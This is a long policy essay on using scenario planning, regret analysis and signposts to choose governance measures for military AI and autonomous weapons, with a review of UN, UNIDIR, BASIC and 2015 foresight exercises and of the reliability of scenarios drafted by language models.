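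The team should also ask who would resist each path. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises some scenarios of gradual loss of control to AI for including feedback that reinforces a trend but omitting feedback that could stop it, such as organised opposition. A team that looks only for lock-in will probably overestimate it. A court ruling, a scandal after a mistaken strike or soldiers' distrust of a system could make a path easier to reverse than it looks in advance.

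### Two decisions now open

Many defence ministries are deciding how to buy AI for targeting, and treaty supporters must decide whether to prepare an alternative to the CCW before its drafting ends in 2028. The table applies the test to the riskier option in each decision.

| Question | Buying a platform that only one company can maintain | Preparing no alternative to the CCW before the end of 2028 |
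|---|---|---|
| Worlds harder to reach | Those with state developers, and those in which an officer approves each strike if the software has no step for it | A binding treaty by 2035, if any party blocks the text |
| Cost of return | New software, converted data, retraining and a period with two systems | A late start elsewhere, perhaps without the great powers |
| Who could pay | The ministry, if it has the money and another supplier | Willing states with a host government, as Norway was for cluster munitions |
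| How long the chance lasts | Until the contract is signed, and briefly at each renewal | Until the end of 2028 |

The ministry can reduce the risk of its purchase by paying for a way out. Suppose, with invented figures, that it could leave the single-supplier platform after eight years for €80 million. A contract with open data formats and a right to bring in another company would cut that to €20 million, but would add €15 million to the price. The extra terms pay for themselves if the chance of having to leave is above:

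15 ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.25, or 25 per cent

A ministry that expects stable relations with its supplier might put the chance below 25 per cent over eight years, but that figure does not seem too high given that the Anthropic dispute began less than a year after the contract. The calculation also leaves out the value of being able to threaten to leave, which could help the ministry in any argument over price or limits on use. The purchase is a branch point mainly if the ministry signs without terms that make leaving easier.

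Supporters who stay in the CCW for now can still leave later, so staying is not a branch point. Reaching the end of 2028 with no host, draft or group of willing states could be one, because the treaty timetable leaves no room for delay. The downside of preparing is small compared with that of losing a year. The main risk is that opponents could present preparation as proof that supporters never wanted consensus. The cluster munitions talks suggest that a rival process can also prompt the CCW to act, though this is only one case. On balance, supporters should prepare early but delay the decision to leave, because leaving could lose them great-power participation that they may not be able to regain.

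### Why clustering cannot find branch points

Cluster analysis compares end states, so it could not have identified either of these choices. In the invented ministry's list, bundles 2221 and 2222 differ only in who develops most systems, and 2211 and 2221 differ only in great-power relations, so both pairs are at a distance of 1. A ministry might change its suppliers in a few years, but it cannot bring hostile blocs into dialogue by itself.

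The distance between two worlds is also the same in both directions, although moving one way is often harder than moving back. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025 after six months' notice, whereas negotiating a treaty and bringing it into force takes years. The difficulty also depends on a world's history. A world without rules would be easier to leave if states had only recently abandoned a treaty, since they would still have a text and officials who knew how to apply it. Pierson compares analysis that leaves out history to a "snapshot" of what should be seen as a moving picture.

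A backcast puts events in order and gives each step a date and an actor, so the team can ask at every step what would happen if the actor chose differently, and when it would be too late to change course. The answers are still the team's guesses, so a backcast can identify a possible branch point but cannot show that the choice made there would be hard to reverse.

Historical cases can provide evidence of what it costs to reverse a choice, as long as the team also looks for choices that people managed to reverse. Writers on path dependence tend to collect examples of lock-in, which makes it seem more common than it is. Railway gauges are a useful case because regions with similar problems had different results. North America had six widely used gauges by the 1870s but adopted a common standard soon after demand for long-distance traffic grew. Spain still has its own gauge, and Puffert reports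 an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion. He finds that costly differences lasted where a network had grown large before the value of a common gauge became clear. For military AI, a team could compare allies that bought similar platforms at different stages of adoption and see which later managed to change supplier.

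## Comparing governance measures across the worlds

A ministry that knows which choices are hard to reverse still has to decide which governance measures deserve its money and diplomats. Officials can test each measure against a set of worlds. They assume that one world has come about, score how well the measure would serve the ministry there, and repeat this for the other worlds, noting where the measure fails and why.

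The reason a measure fails usually suggests what to do about it. The ministry can adopt a measure that works acceptably in every world. It can amend one that fails because of a detail, such as a hotline that operates only while regular summits continue. A measure that is valuable in one world and nearly useless in the others may be worth a little preparation, such as drafting a text and finding a host for a signing conference. Delay makes sense if useful information will arrive soon and the decision is not a branch point.

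### Three measures in three worlds

The invented ministry scores three measures from 0 (no use) to 10 (as good as it could hope for). All the scores are invented.

| Measure | Binding rules | Voluntary rules | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking a treaty | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Confidence-building measures | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| National testing and approval rules | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Seeking a treaty works best in the world where talks produce one, and achieves almost nothing if they collapse. Confidence-building measures, such as warnings about accidents, are most useful alongside voluntary rules, because hostile blocs without rules may not believe each other's warnings. National rules protect the ministry from its own mistakes in every world, but slow its forces when rivals have no such rules.

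### Robustness and regret

A measure is robust if it works acceptably in every world, even if it is not the best in any of them. The ministry has to decide what minimum score counts as acceptable. Only national rules pass if the minimum is 5, and no measure passes if it is 6.

Regret is the amount the ministry would lose in a particular world by not having chosen the best measure for it:

regret = best score in that world − score of the chosen measure

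The best scores in the three worlds are 9, 7 and 5, which gives these regrets:

| Measure | Binding rules | Voluntary rules | No rules | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking a treaty | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Confidence-building measures | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| National testing and approval rules | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the measure with the smallest maximum regret. Here that measure is national rules. They are the best choice only in the world without rules, but in the other worlds they are never much worse than the best choice.

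The rule needs no probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody can give reliable ones for 2035. But it compares measures only with one another, so the measure it selects may still be poor. If national rules scored 2 instead of 5 in the no-rules world, their maximum regret would still be 2 and the rule would still select them, although they would no longer be robust. The rule also assumes that a fall from 9 to 7 matters as much as a fall from 5 to 3, an assumption officials rarely have in mind when they assign scores.

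Adding a bad option can change which measure wins. Suppose an official proposes hosting a permanent office for voluntary standards, which scores 2, 10 and 0. Its maximum regret is 7, so the ministry would not choose it. But it raises the best score in the voluntary world to 10, which increases the maximum regret of national rules to 4. Confidence-building measures now win because their maximum regret is still 3. The ministry should therefore agree on a list of serious options before scoring any of them.

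The result also depends on how futures are grouped into worlds. The voluntary world includes futures with great-power dialogue and futures with hostile blocs, and a warning system would probably work better with dialogue. If confidence-building measures score 9 with dialogue and 5 with hostile blocs, their average is still 7. But if the two kinds of future are scored as separate worlds, national rules and confidence-building measures tie, each with a maximum regret of 3. A team should look at the bundles inside a world before giving it a single score.

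The regret table can also show which amendments would help. A simpler warning system that hostile blocs would use might raise the score of confidence-building measures in the no-rules world from 3 to 5. The measures would then be robust, with a minimum score of 5, but their maximum regret would still be 3 because it occurs in the binding world.

### When a measure changes the odds

If the ministry is willing to use probabilities, it can calculate expected scores. Let p be the chance of the binding world, and suppose that the other two are equally likely. Then:

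- Seeking a treaty: 9p + (4 + 1)(1 − p) ÷ 2 = 2.5 + 6.5p
- National rules: 7p + (6 + 5)(1 − p) ÷ 2 = 5.5 + 1.5p

Seeking a treaty is better than relying on national rules only if p is above 0.6. At p = 0.2, seeking a treaty scores 3.8 and national rules score 5.8, so national rules look like the clear choice.

That comparison assumes that the ministry's choice does not affect the chance of a treaty, but the purpose of seeking a treaty is to make one more likely. If the effort raised the chance from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected score of seeking a treaty would be 2.5 + 6.5 × 0.6 = 6.4. This is higher than the 5.8 for national rules alone, which would leave the chance at 0.2. The regret table cannot show this effect because it includes the treaty's full regret of 4 in the no-rules world, even if the effort makes that world much less likely.

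A backcast can help judge whether the effort could raise the chance that far. The ministry's earlier backcast gave its route to the treaty world a chance of about 8 per cent. Even if its diplomats could guarantee the first step, a binding text by 2028, the chance would rise only to 28 per cent because the other three steps would still be uncertain. Seeking a treaty would then score 4.3, compared with 5.6 for national rules at the original 8 per cent. An official who claims that diplomacy can raise the chance to 60 per cent should have to show which of the later steps would also become more likely, and how.

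The ministry could also do both. Suppose the combination scores one point less than the better of the two measures in each world, because staff have to divide their time. Its scores are 8, 5 and 4, and its maximum regret is 2, the same as for national rules alone. With a starting chance of 0.2, the combination has a higher expected score than national rules if the effort raises the chance above about 0.37, while seeking only a treaty would have to raise it above about 0.51. The combination is therefore the better way to pursue a treaty when nobody is sure how much diplomacy can achieve.

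### What real exercises proposed

The published exercise closest to this kind of test is a short essay, *What if the U.S. Military Neglects AI?* (Kallenborn, 2019). It describes three worlds for 2040 in which American forces have little AI. In AI Explosion, drone swarms dominate the battlefield. In AI Trinity, AI also threatens nuclear deterrence, and in AI Fizzle it changes little. Kallenborn then looks for measures that would be useful in all three, including regular unclassified reports to Congress on the risks of military AI, stronger electronic and cyber warfare, more adaptable organisations and better protection of nuclear forces.

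Kallenborn does not score these measures, but his worlds suggest that they would not work equally well. Jamming works in AI Fizzle, but electronic warfare is less effective in AI Explosion because the drones need fewer outside signals, even though the United States would need it more there. The reports to Congress are easier to justify, since they require few resources and would help show which world is arriving.

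UNIDIR tested its five worlds for 2045 on a larger group. Grand-Clément describes five workshops in 2023 with more than 60 participants, followed by 22 interviews. The workshops and interviews produced a list of 18 problems and many possible responses, which she calls "pathways for action" and says are not recommendations. The responses for technology include regular horizon scanning, criteria for when a new technology needs formal talks, better export controls, and discussions that do not have to end in consensus. Others are much broader, such as reform of the Security Council.

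Workshop participants used the worlds to find problems, but nobody scored the responses in each world. As a next step, Grand-Clément suggests comparing the effort each pathway needs with its likely return. She writes that the pathways need trust, transparency, solidarity and accountability to succeed. Those conditions are most common in A Modern Utopia, where the pathways are least urgent. Participants thought the UN would have no role in Paradise Lost, so pathways that rely on the UN would fail there.

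Before participants saw the worlds, UNIDIR used a questionnaire to ask them how the individual projections compared with the future they expected and the one they wanted. Among the 34 who answered, most of them UN staff, A Modern Utopia had a 95 per cent match with the future they wanted but only 23 per cent with the one they expected. War and Peace had the highest match with the expected future, at 70 per cent. These figures measure resemblance, not probability, but they indicate that participants were proposing measures for a world they did not expect.

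The UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, a group of outside experts who advise the secretary-general, carried out a second exercise at his request in 2024 and 2025. The exercise also looked ahead to 2045 but did not build alternative worlds. The board's interim report, the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2024), explains that UNIDIR and the UN's disarmament office designed the exercise around "futures wheels". Participants put a trend in the middle, note its direct effects around it, and then add the effects of those effects. This method is good for finding overlooked consequences, but it cannot show whether a measure would survive in a different political world.

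The final report, the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025), makes 17 recommendations. The Board asks states to review new weapons for compliance with international law, act against malicious uses of technology at home, and hold structured talks on military AI in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. It also proposes a summit before 2030. Members considered a permanent UN body to monitor technology but left the idea for further discussion. The Board had members from the United States, Russia and China, so its agreement is more impressive than agreement among Western experts alone would be. Its mixed membership may also explain why many of the recommendations are general.

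The third exercise comes from the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank in London. In *Mapping the Influence of Disruptive Technologies on Future Arms Control Agreements*, Spedding (2024) examined 22 technological trends for Canada's defence department, asking how each might affect nuclear weapons, the verification of agreements and the conditions for negotiating them. He concluded that technology would change nuclear weapons very little but would transform the conditions in which states negotiate about them. He rated autonomous weapons "very influential" on those conditions and military decision-support software "influential".

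Spedding recommends working with allies and adversaries to restore the conditions for arms control, setting up public expert groups to monitor important technologies, and developing ways to verify AI-generated content. He also names who would have to act, so that Canada can prioritize what it can do alone. Identifying who would have to act is a useful substitute for scoring measures across worlds when a team has not built any.

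### Which proposals assume cooperation

A ministry can apply a rough version of the test to all three sets of proposals by asking who would have to agree to each proposal and whether they would still agree in a world of hostile blocs.

| Proposal | Source | Who has to act | With hostile blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews of new weapons | United Nations | One government | Holds |
| National action against malicious use | United Nations | One government | Holds, but only within its borders |
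| Public groups that monitor technology | Spedding | One government | Holds |
| Horizon scanning | Grand-Clément | UN bodies or willing states | Holds |
| More decisions at regional level | Grand-Clément | Neighbouring states | Holds where neighbours get on |
| General Assembly talks on military AI | United Nations | A majority of states | Talks continue, but rivals may stay away |
| Shared categories of risk | United Nations | States, including rivals | Doubtful |
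| Principles from the UN Disarmament Commission | United Nations | All members, by consensus | Probably fails |
| Restoring the conditions for arms control | Spedding | Rivals | Fails until relations improve |

Weapons reviews don't depend on a treaty. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires them, but the United States, which never ratified it, reviews its weapons anyway. Many of the measures that work in every world, however, consist of monitoring, reviewing and reporting. They are robust partly because they require little of states, and none of them would limit a rival's weapons.

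Confidence-building measures are harder to score. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), the Board's next project separates trust-building measures, which often need long political investment, from confidence-building measures, which can work even between states that distrust each other. The Board cites the 1988 agreement in which India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every year since 1992, despite several military crises. This suggests that a narrow measure, such as warning a rival about an AI accident, could work between hostile blocs, and that the ministry's score of 3 may be too low.

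The Board also found that states lose interest in such measures when they stand alone, but that measures tied to a larger agreement weaken if that agreement ends. It expects measures for new technologies to remain modest and non-binding in the near term. It will make its full recommendations in June 2027.

### Setting signposts

The ministry's choice depends on which world is emerging, so it needs to know when to reconsider. A signpost is an observable event that planners agree in advance to treat as evidence that one world is becoming more likely. Each signpost needs a source, a threshold, a deadline and a planned response.

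News reports of the CCW decision in November 2026 show why the threshold has to be set in advance. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding ban. The New Indian Express headline, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), was more hopeful. Officials could have used either report to support what they already believed. If they had written down in October that the signpost was a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, it would have been clear that the decision did not meet it.

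Spedding lists indicators for each of his trends, but most lack a threshold. One for military decision support is "AI tactical advisors deployed in the field". The Maven system's role in the 2026 strikes on Iran may meet this, depending on whether software that helps identify targets counts as an adviser. His most precise indicator is an order for more than ten underwater drones, though even that has no deadline. The United Nations' *Action 27(e)*, a page that tracks one promise from its 2024 Pact for the Future, is more specific. It names a report, the office responsible and a deadline of 20 August 2025. But it tracks whether officials published the report, which is little evidence of the conditions the report describes.

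The ministry could use these three signposts, whose thresholds are illustrative:

| World | Threshold and deadline | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | At least two of the United States, Russia and China publicly accept a binding text by 31 December 2027 | Official statements to the CCW experts | Move more diplomats to treaty work |
| Voluntary rules | Over half the states at the April 2027 REAIM summit in Nairobi sign its text, including the United States or China | The hosts' list of signatories | Invest in confidence-building measures |
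| No rules | Three states have each ordered at least 1,000 weapons that nobody can stop after launch, by 31 December 2028 | Defence budgets, contracts and manufacturers' announcements | Tighten national testing and improve defences |

The first deadline leaves a year to prepare another forum before the CCW's drafting ends. The Nairobi threshold would be a clear improvement on the previous summit, where fewer than half of the states attending signed. The third signpost is the weakest, because governments may hide such orders or remove human control later with a software update, so its absence would give the ministry little reassurance. The *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) describes two further sources that could help: an online portal of national AI policies and a new project, the Science and Technology Watchtower, which gives early warning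 of technical developments.

A good signpost is much more likely to appear if its world is coming than if it isn't. Let a be the chance of seeing it in the first case and b in the second. If the world's chance was p beforehand and the signpost appears, the new chance is:

pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)b]

Suppose p is 0.2 for the binding world, and that the signpost, acceptance by the great powers, has a 60 per cent chance of appearing by the deadline if that world is coming and a 5 per cent chance if it is not. If the signpost appears, the chance of the binding world rises to 0.12 ÷ 0.16 = 0.75, which is above the 0.6 at which seeking a treaty beats national rules. If the deadline passes without it, the chance falls to about 0.10.

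Large votes in the General Assembly are less useful as evidence. If another large majority had a 95 per cent chance of appearing in the first case and an 80 per cent chance in the second, it would raise the probability of the first case only from 20 to 23 per cent. The count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* has a similar weakness, because it could rise to 120 without any change in US, Russian or Chinese policy.

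### Whether anyone changed a decision

Governments and UN bodies have clearly taken an interest in this kind of work, but there is little evidence that it has changed their decisions. The secretary-general requested the Advisory Board's exercise, Canada's defence department paid for Spedding's study, and Norway used morphological analysis in its 2007 defence review. These examples don't show that any decision would have been different without the work.

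The best candidate at the UN is the Board's call in July 2025 for structured talks on military AI. That December, the General Assembly passed the resolution that led to the Geneva exchanges of June 2026. But the Assembly had already taken up the subject in 2024, which the Board had welcomed, so the talks might well have happened anyway. The Board also asked to return to military uses of new technology. The secretary-general instead chose confidence-building measures as the Board's theme for 2026 and 2027, and that theme covers part of the subject. The Board's account of its 2026 discussions does not cover what governments did with its 17 recommendations.

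The evidence of UNIDIR's influence is clearer for work other than the 2045 scenarios. An international conference on explosive weapons in populated areas echoed its recommendations, and its research informed a system for reporting on ammunition management. The Watchtower resembles the horizon scanning that Grand-Clément suggested, so UNIDIR may have acted on its own study, but the director's description of the project does not link the two.

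The exercises are also too closely linked for similar proposals to count as evidence that others have taken up the ideas. UNIDIR helped design the Board's exercise, and the Board's members are UNIDIR's trustees. One of them, Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, helped host the first workshop on the 2045 worlds.

Some influence may have gone unrecorded, since governments rarely publish the reasons for their decisions. Grand-Clément warns that it will be hard to tell which pathway caused an improvement if several operate at once. A ministry could produce better evidence with little effort by recording its preferred measure before an exercise and any change afterwards, then asking the officials responsible why they changed their minds.

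## Checking whether an exercise can be trusted

A ministry reading a finished scenario report can ask whether another team would have produced similar scenarios, whether earlier exercises of this kind described anything like what later happened, and whether people who use scenarios make better decisions. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the others. Several teams could agree because they share a mistaken assumption, and a scenario that never came about could still have helped a minister avoid signing a bad contract.

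### Would another team get the same worlds?

The easiest check is to rerun the software on the original ratings. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) made this possible for *Projections of Earth's technosphere* by publishing the data behind its ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years, which they built by morphological analysis. But a rerun keeps the researchers' choices, such as their decision that politics can take four forms (rule by one, by a few, by all or by none), so it can catch little besides arithmetic mistakes. A more demanding check is to give the same question to new experts and have them choose the factors and outcomes themselves. Nobody appears to have done this for the published exercises on military AI.

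In the invented ministry's example, a single disagreement could give two teams quite different lists. If one team thought a government might require an officer's approval without a treaty and the other ruled this out, the first would allow 14 combinations and the second eight. Only 57 per cent of the longer list would then appear in both.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, give some evidence that results depend on how a question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median date was 2116. Part of that 69-year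 gap is reasonable, because employers may be slow to adopt what machines can do. But different wordings of the same definition can also shift the forecast by 10 to 15 years.

The choice of experts also affects the results. Sarma and colleagues describe a forecasting tournament in which skilled general forecasters and subject specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. A scenario team drawn from one group would probably write different scenarios from a team drawn from the other. Sarma and colleagues also found that nobody had systematically tried to reproduce the most influential models of AI timelines, check them for coding errors or test them with other assumptions.

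A team can at least measure how sensitive its scenarios are to small errors. Ross and Ross vary their influence scores at random over many runs and report the share of runs in which each scenario stays consistent. A high share means the scenario does not depend on one doubtful score. But every run uses the same 15 factors, so the figure cannot show what a different panel would have chosen.

### Two futures for 2025

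*The Future of Weaponized Unmanned Systems* (Asano, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2015) described two futures for 2025 and is one of the few exercises whose scenarios about military AI can be compared with events. Its seven authors belonged to the Global Governance Futures programme, which brought together 25 young professionals from China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They included a bank economist, an epidemiologist and a consultant to the Pentagon.

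Between June 2014 and May 2015, the group listed about 40 factors and kept 15 that seemed both influential and uncertain. It gave each factor at least two outcomes, which made at least 32,768 possible combinations. It then ran a cross-impact balance analysis in ScenarioWizard to find the consistent ones, picked two, and wrote a dated history leading to each. The group did not publish its ratings or the number of consistent combinations, so readers cannot check why it chose these two.

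In the "fractured world", a terrorist network with over 100,000 fighters succeeds Islamic State. The United States and the European Union fight it with DefenseNet, which uses machine learning to find targets but needs a person to authorise each attack. In April 2020, a Chinese military drone loses contact and strays into Japanese-controlled airspace. Japan shoots it down, and the two countries come close to war. The United States and Britain block a treaty on fully autonomous weapons. In 2025, China, India and Japan lead a statement of intent to limit armed drones.

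In the "new world order" scenario, pirates and terrorists turn drones into weapons against targets in several countries. In the worst attack, in 2018, they send a fully autonomous American drone into the US embassy in Islamabad. In 2020, public anger leads ten military powers, including the United States, Russia and China, to adopt a two-year moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. They sign a treaty in June 2024, and it takes effect in December 2025.

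The finished stories contradict the group's table of outcomes in several places. According to the table, terrorism loses influence in the new world order, and accidents and misuse matter less in politics, yet in the story attacks with hijacked drones bring about the treaty. Enforcement is also rated "certain" in the fractured world, where states fail to agree on any enforceable treaty. The writers probably moved away from the ratings as the stories developed. Software can check a combination of outcomes, but a person still has to check the story against that combination.

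### The score

The table compares the main claims with events up to the end of 2025.

| Subject | Expected by 2025 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by states | Central to fighting terrorism and to rivalry in East Asia | Central to a large war in Europe | Partly right |
| Use by armed groups | Mostly hijacked military drones | Mostly adapted commercial drones, or drones from friendly states | Partly right |
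| Autonomy | Fully autonomous American drones on patrol by 2018, or a person authorising DefenseNet's attacks | Some autonomous attacks, on a disputed scale | Unclear |
| Exports | Little about sales, with ten main producers | Turkey, China and Iran became major suppliers | Mostly missed |
| International rules | A regional statement, or a binding ban | Voluntary norms and UN resolutions, but no treaty | One scenario right about the treaty, both wrong about who would lead |

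Drones became much more important to armed forces, as they did in both scenarios. Neither scenario included a full-scale war between states like the one in which Russia and Ukraine were using cheap drones in very large numbers by 2025. Armed groups also used drones. Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and the Houthis in Yemen attacked ships with drones of Iranian design from late 2023. The closest match to these attacks in the scenarios is a minor episode in which a small commercial drone carries a bomb into a French party's headquarters.

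Asano and colleagues rightly expected jamming to become important. In their 2015 "new world order" scenario, it helps turn states against autonomy because terrorists use it to redirect an American drone. In Ukraine, jamming gave both armies a reason to want more autonomy, since a drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is harder to stop. A planner who had relied on the scenario would have expected jamming to push policy away from autonomy.

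The scenarios' ten leading producers do not include Turkey, which sold its Bayraktar TB2 to around 30 countries, or Iran, which supplied Russia. The fractured-world scenario correctly showed no treaty in place, but it also showed Russia and India campaigning for one. Russia in fact opposed a treaty throughout, and India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

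These scores are judgements, and another reader might reasonably change one or two. Many of the 2015 claims have no threshold, so turning the table into a percentage would be misleading.

### What counts as a failure

The new world order scenario did not come about, but that alone does not make it a failure. The two scenarios contradict each other, so at most one could have happened, and they were presented as "potential histories, not predictions". A government might also act on a scenario's warning and prevent the events it describes. The fractured world scenario likewise deserves little credit for being right that there would be no treaty, because the pair covered both outcomes and one of them was almost certain to be right.

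A set of scenarios fails if it leaves out an event that matters to its users and that informed people could have imagined at the time. This set failed in that way by leaving out a large war in Europe, since Russia had annexed Crimea and fighting had begun in eastern Ukraine before the group first met in June 2014. Leaving out Turkey is easier to forvige, because Turkey's TB2 drone first fired a missile in tests at the end of 2015, months after publication. A set can also fail because all its scenarios share a wrong assumption. In both scenarios here, terrorism is the main reason great powers build or restrict armed drones, but competition between states turned out to matter more.

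*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) applies a similar standard to software-generated scenarios. Its program started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events per scenario. Together, the scenarios put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war by 1 January 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2 per cent of the time (5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13). But the researchers presumably knew about the wars when they wrote the program's rules, so the result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

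The same program's scenarios for the Suez Canal included the March 2021 blockage and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but missed the production stoppages of January 2024. Counting only misses would favor longer lists of scenarios, and a list of every possible combination of events would miss nothing but be useless. A fair score therefore also has to include the number of scenarios.

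### Vivid stories and better decisions

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then suspend relations. Adding a condition cannot raise the chance, yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent when the invasion was included and 0.14 per cent when it was not mentioned. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving a reason for it.

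Working through many stories does not necessarily fix this. The political scientist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that experts who had explored detailed scenarios gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent, because each story had become more believable without making the others less so. A team that wants probabilities should therefore ask for them before anyone writes a narrative, and require them to total 100 per cent.

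Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that scenario planning reduces bias as mixed. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), written for the US Army, is more favourable. It lists better decisions among the benefits of scenario planning and calls it "proven" to reduce overconfidence and other biases. "Proven" is too strong, and Abdelwahed and colleagues' description seems fairer. For the claim about bias, the report cites a 1995 article by Paul Schoemaker that explains the method to managers, and for the claim about decisions, a 2013 paper by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf. It gives no sample sizes or effects for either.

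In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published field experiments that are closer to a ministry's situation, because the participants were practitioners judging long-term investments in freight transport. After working with a scenario, they tended to favour investments that would be useful in it. Using several scenarios made them prefer flexible options but did not consistently raise or lower their confidence. The results suggest that a ministry workshop with only one future could push officials towards equipment that suits it. The experiments do not show whether the flexible choices turned out better, which would take decades to learn.

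Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for such experiments. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Officials who enjoyed a workshop could also misjudge its effect on their work.

Scenarios cannot improve decisions if decision-makers never see them. The National Academies committee found no substantive evidence that the US Army connects its work on futures with its science and technology programmes. One futures programme usually meets at the secret level, and the Army's own scientists have difficulty obtaining its reports. Another, the Mad Scientist Initiative, publishes its work openly but has no route for passing ideas to projects.

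Sarma and colleagues see a related gap in AI forecasting. Knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening is little help to an official who does not know whether any available policy would change those odds. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a timeline would shift under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. They also want forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can yet have a track record of forecasting AGI. A scenario team could similarly attach a few short-term questions to each scenario and publish the results.

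### Whose assumptions?

*Sharpening the Tools of Foresight Analysis and Scenario Planning* (2026) brings these methods together with critical security studies and notes that scenario exercises promise to reduce future risks by informing action now. Scholars in that field examine who gets to define a threat and who benefits from the definition. They object that defence ministries pay for many exercises, choose the experts and set the question, so the results tend to confirm what the ministries already believe. They also object that a government that prepares for an imagined arms race may start one, because its rivals see the preparations and respond.

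The "missile gap" is an example of the danger. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped reduce the estimate of launchers in service to between 10 and 25. By then the supposed gap had become an argument for building more American missiles. The researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race is risky even if no race is under way, because it discourages cooperation and encourages developers to neglect safety.

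Sarma and colleagues accept that forecasts can shape what they predict. Moore's law, for example, began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips and became a target for the whole industry. They also describe how OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when the company announced its model's results.

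Defenders of scenario work reply that describing several futures is meant to prevent this kind of fixation on one, and that preparing for a war is different from expecting or wanting it. Sarma and colleagues, for example, think a conflict over Taiwan deserves full plans even if people consider it unlikely. The National Academies committee would also bring in more outsiders, because it considers a mixture of experience essential to good foresight.

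The reply is persuasive for an exercise that includes a world without an arms race and explains how states reached it. Very few published scenarios for military AI include cooperative great powers, so the reply describes good practice better than usual practice. The 2015 exercise also suggests that the choice of participants can matter as much as the sponsor. A German foundation supported it, and in one of its futures Western governments block the rules, a scenario that a Western defence ministry would probably not commission. But the programme had no fellows from Russia, Ukraine, Turkey or Iran, countries central to much of what it missed.

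### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can now draft dozens of scenarios in minutes, which makes repetition easy. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023), an early test, asked 42 experts to distinguish human-written scenarios about Europe from those written by three OpenAI models. The experts could not, and on average they rated the human-written ones as the least human-like. Each scenario was only one sentence long, so the test could not show whether a model can keep a complex story consistent. The models also gave nearly the same future for different years, and one produced an identical sentence about hydrogen energy for 2030, 2040 and 2050. Current models are far more capable and may well no longer have this problem.

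Lack of variety seems more persistent. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which language models' answers to creativity tests resembled one another much more than people's answers did. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a game in which players choose a number from 11 to 20. The models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. A simulated panel with so little variety could agree on a future for military AI without considering the alternatives.

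*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic, because models draw on far more cases than any one person can know. But it also expects them to replace errors that differ from person to person with errors that recur. That matters because averaging removes only errors that differ. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of r, their average rating is about as reliable as that of this many independent experts:

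n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Suppose r is 0.3 for five people and 0.8 for five characters played by one model (both figures are invented). The five people are then worth about 2.3 independent experts, and the five characters about 1.2. Adding more characters would hardly help. Using models from different companies might help more, though those models also tend to give similar answers.

Three language models wrote most of Sarma and colleagues' review, which makes it a test of machine drafting. Human reviewers kept finding references to papers that did not exist, wrong dates, outdated facts and claims that went beyond their sources. The drafts also repeated points and changed terminology between sections. Correcting them took dozens of rounds, and each co-author checked every reference. The team saw no sign that the errors favoured one conclusion, but still watched for blind spots that the models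 might share. That caution was sensible because the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose progress the review assesses.

For now, a ministry could use language models to produce many rough scenarios and to check finished ones for contradictions. People should still choose the final set and look hardest for futures that none of the models proposed.

### A checklist for readers

| What to check | Sign of a fault |
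|---|---|
| Participants and sponsor | The report does not name them, or nobody comes from countries central to the subject |
| Repeatability | Ratings, exclusions and the reasons for them are missing |
| Sensitivity | Nobody tested whether one expert, factor or rating changes the worlds |
| Consistency | The stories contradict the table of outcomes |
| Shared assumptions | Every world contains the same rivalry or arms race, with no explanation |
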